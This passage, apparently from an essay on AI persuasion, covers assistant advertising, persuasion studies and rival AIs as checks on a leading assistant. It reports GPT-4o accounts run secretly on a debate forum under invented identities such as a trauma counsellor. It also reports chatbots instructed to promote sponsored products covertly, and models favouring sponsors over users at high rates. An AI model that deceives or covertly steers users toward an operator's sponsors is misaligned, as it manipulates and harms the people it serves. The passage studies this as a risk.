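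A more capable AI may not automatically be more persuasive. Simon describes a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people in which larger models persuaded better, but extra training aimed at persuasion mattered more than size. Tailoring arguments to each person's attitudes and background had little effect. A model needs people to practise persuasion on, whereas in mathematics a computer can mark its answers. Hiring enough people would be expensive, but a company with a popular assistant already has them as users.

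Linch also reports a case of AI doing better outside the laboratory. In tests at OpenAI, contractors ranked GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, and these seem to have reached the 98th percentile. The accounts claimed a reputation they hadn't earned by inventing backgrounds, including that of a trauma counsellor, and readers had no record to check. Because the forum's users had asked for arguments, this case doesn't show that an AI can get attention from people who haven't offered it.

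### Whether a familiar assistant already has people's attention

People open an assistant because they want to hear from it, so it doesn't have to interrupt them, as a campaign's text message does, or pay to reach them. If Tadepalli is right that experiments make AI look more persuasive by giving it an attentive audience that trusts it, then a familiar assistant has both advantages outside the laboratory too.

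But people who pay attention to an assistant are usually thinking about something other than politics, so the chatbot in the eight-week field experiment rarely had a chance to bring it up. A more capable assistant might find more chances, or users might ask it about more of their lives, including how to vote. It could also wait for subjects on which a user has no opinion yet, which would avoid Simon's second obstacle.

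The difficulty disappears when a user asks for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

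| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

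The labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Hiding the promotion made it less effective, as one would expect if the persuader has to hold back, but the chatbot still did far better than the search engine.

Participants could exchange their book for $1. About a third kept the book, whichever method they had used to find it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books, so most people stood by their choice. This fits Binder's theory quite well, since a chatbot can often find a sponsored book that the reader will like when it has a fifth of a large catalogue to choose from. It also suggests that being found out may do a persuader little harm when the stakes are low. Salvi and colleagues didn't test whether people would take the same chatbot's advice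 again, and the chatbot had no track record with the participants.

### What the operator earns from

Companies that run assistants are already tempted to sell influence over recommendations. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), it promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would label them and keep them visually separate, and that it would not show them near sensitive subjects such as health or politics during the test. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics".

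We would expect that if the answers hadn't changed. It would reassure us less about a slanted assistant, because trust ratings in the eight-week experiment held up even as users became less willing to stay.

The system's design supports OpenAI's promise. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), separate models and code choose the ads, an auction sets their position and price, and the ads appear below the reply. The programme was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August and covered 89 countries by late October.

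The company still decides how the answering model behaves, and selling ads changes how the company wants it to behave. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic, a competitor, gave this as a reason for keeping its own assistant free of ads. If a user says he can't sleep, an assistant that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell him as well as to work out why. Even ads outside the answers reward a company for keeping people in conversation longer than they need. Anthropic also warned that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument suits its interests, and it left itself room to change its mind openly.

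OpenAI's advertising programme has expanded. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had started to accept some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March. Accepting health advertisers doesn't necessarily mean showing ads beside conversations about health, and OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand the programme as its safeguards improved. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to an AI sponsored by the advertiser without leaving ChatGPT. Some of the user's trust in ChatGPT may carry over to that AI.

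If an operator told its assistant to favour sponsors, current models would often comply. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time, and GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored alternatives 94% of the time. For now, users can counter this by asking for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request of this kind removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except where the products were harmful. A table presumably helps because it puts the alternatives side by side. A more capable assistant with stricter instructions could supply the table but choose columns that favour the sponsor.

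### Rival assistants as a check

A company that slants its assistant's advice gives competitors a reason to expose it, and they could use their own AI to look for evidence. Users could also have a second assistant check the first one's advice. Binder considers a version of this in which each person has a "guardian-angel AI" that compares offers and negotiates for her. Competition would also force each AI to take a smaller share of the benefit from the deals it arranged.

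Cheap persuasion might also spread influence more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), say that powerful people could use persuasive AI to gain still more influence, but that it could also help public defenders, small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. Whether it helps these groups depends on their having access to systems about as good as their opponents'.

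Binder doubts that competition would stay even, because a slightly better AI would find better deals and could use the proceeds to improve further. A gap in accuracy would also make a second opinion from a rival AI less useful. Suppose a user's main assistant is right 96% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a rival is right 94% of the time, with independent mistakes. When they disagree, the rival is right about 40% of the time, so its objection is worth hearing. If the main assistant improves to 99% and the rival doesn't improve, that figure falls to 14%, and if the main assistant reaches 99.9%, it falls below 2%.

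These figures apply to an honest leading assistant, but the user wants the rival to check whether the leader is honest. If she settles disagreements by past accuracy, she will side with the leader even when it is lying. A less accurate rival can still protect her by pointing to a document or calculation she can verify, because then she doesn't have to decide which assistant to trust.
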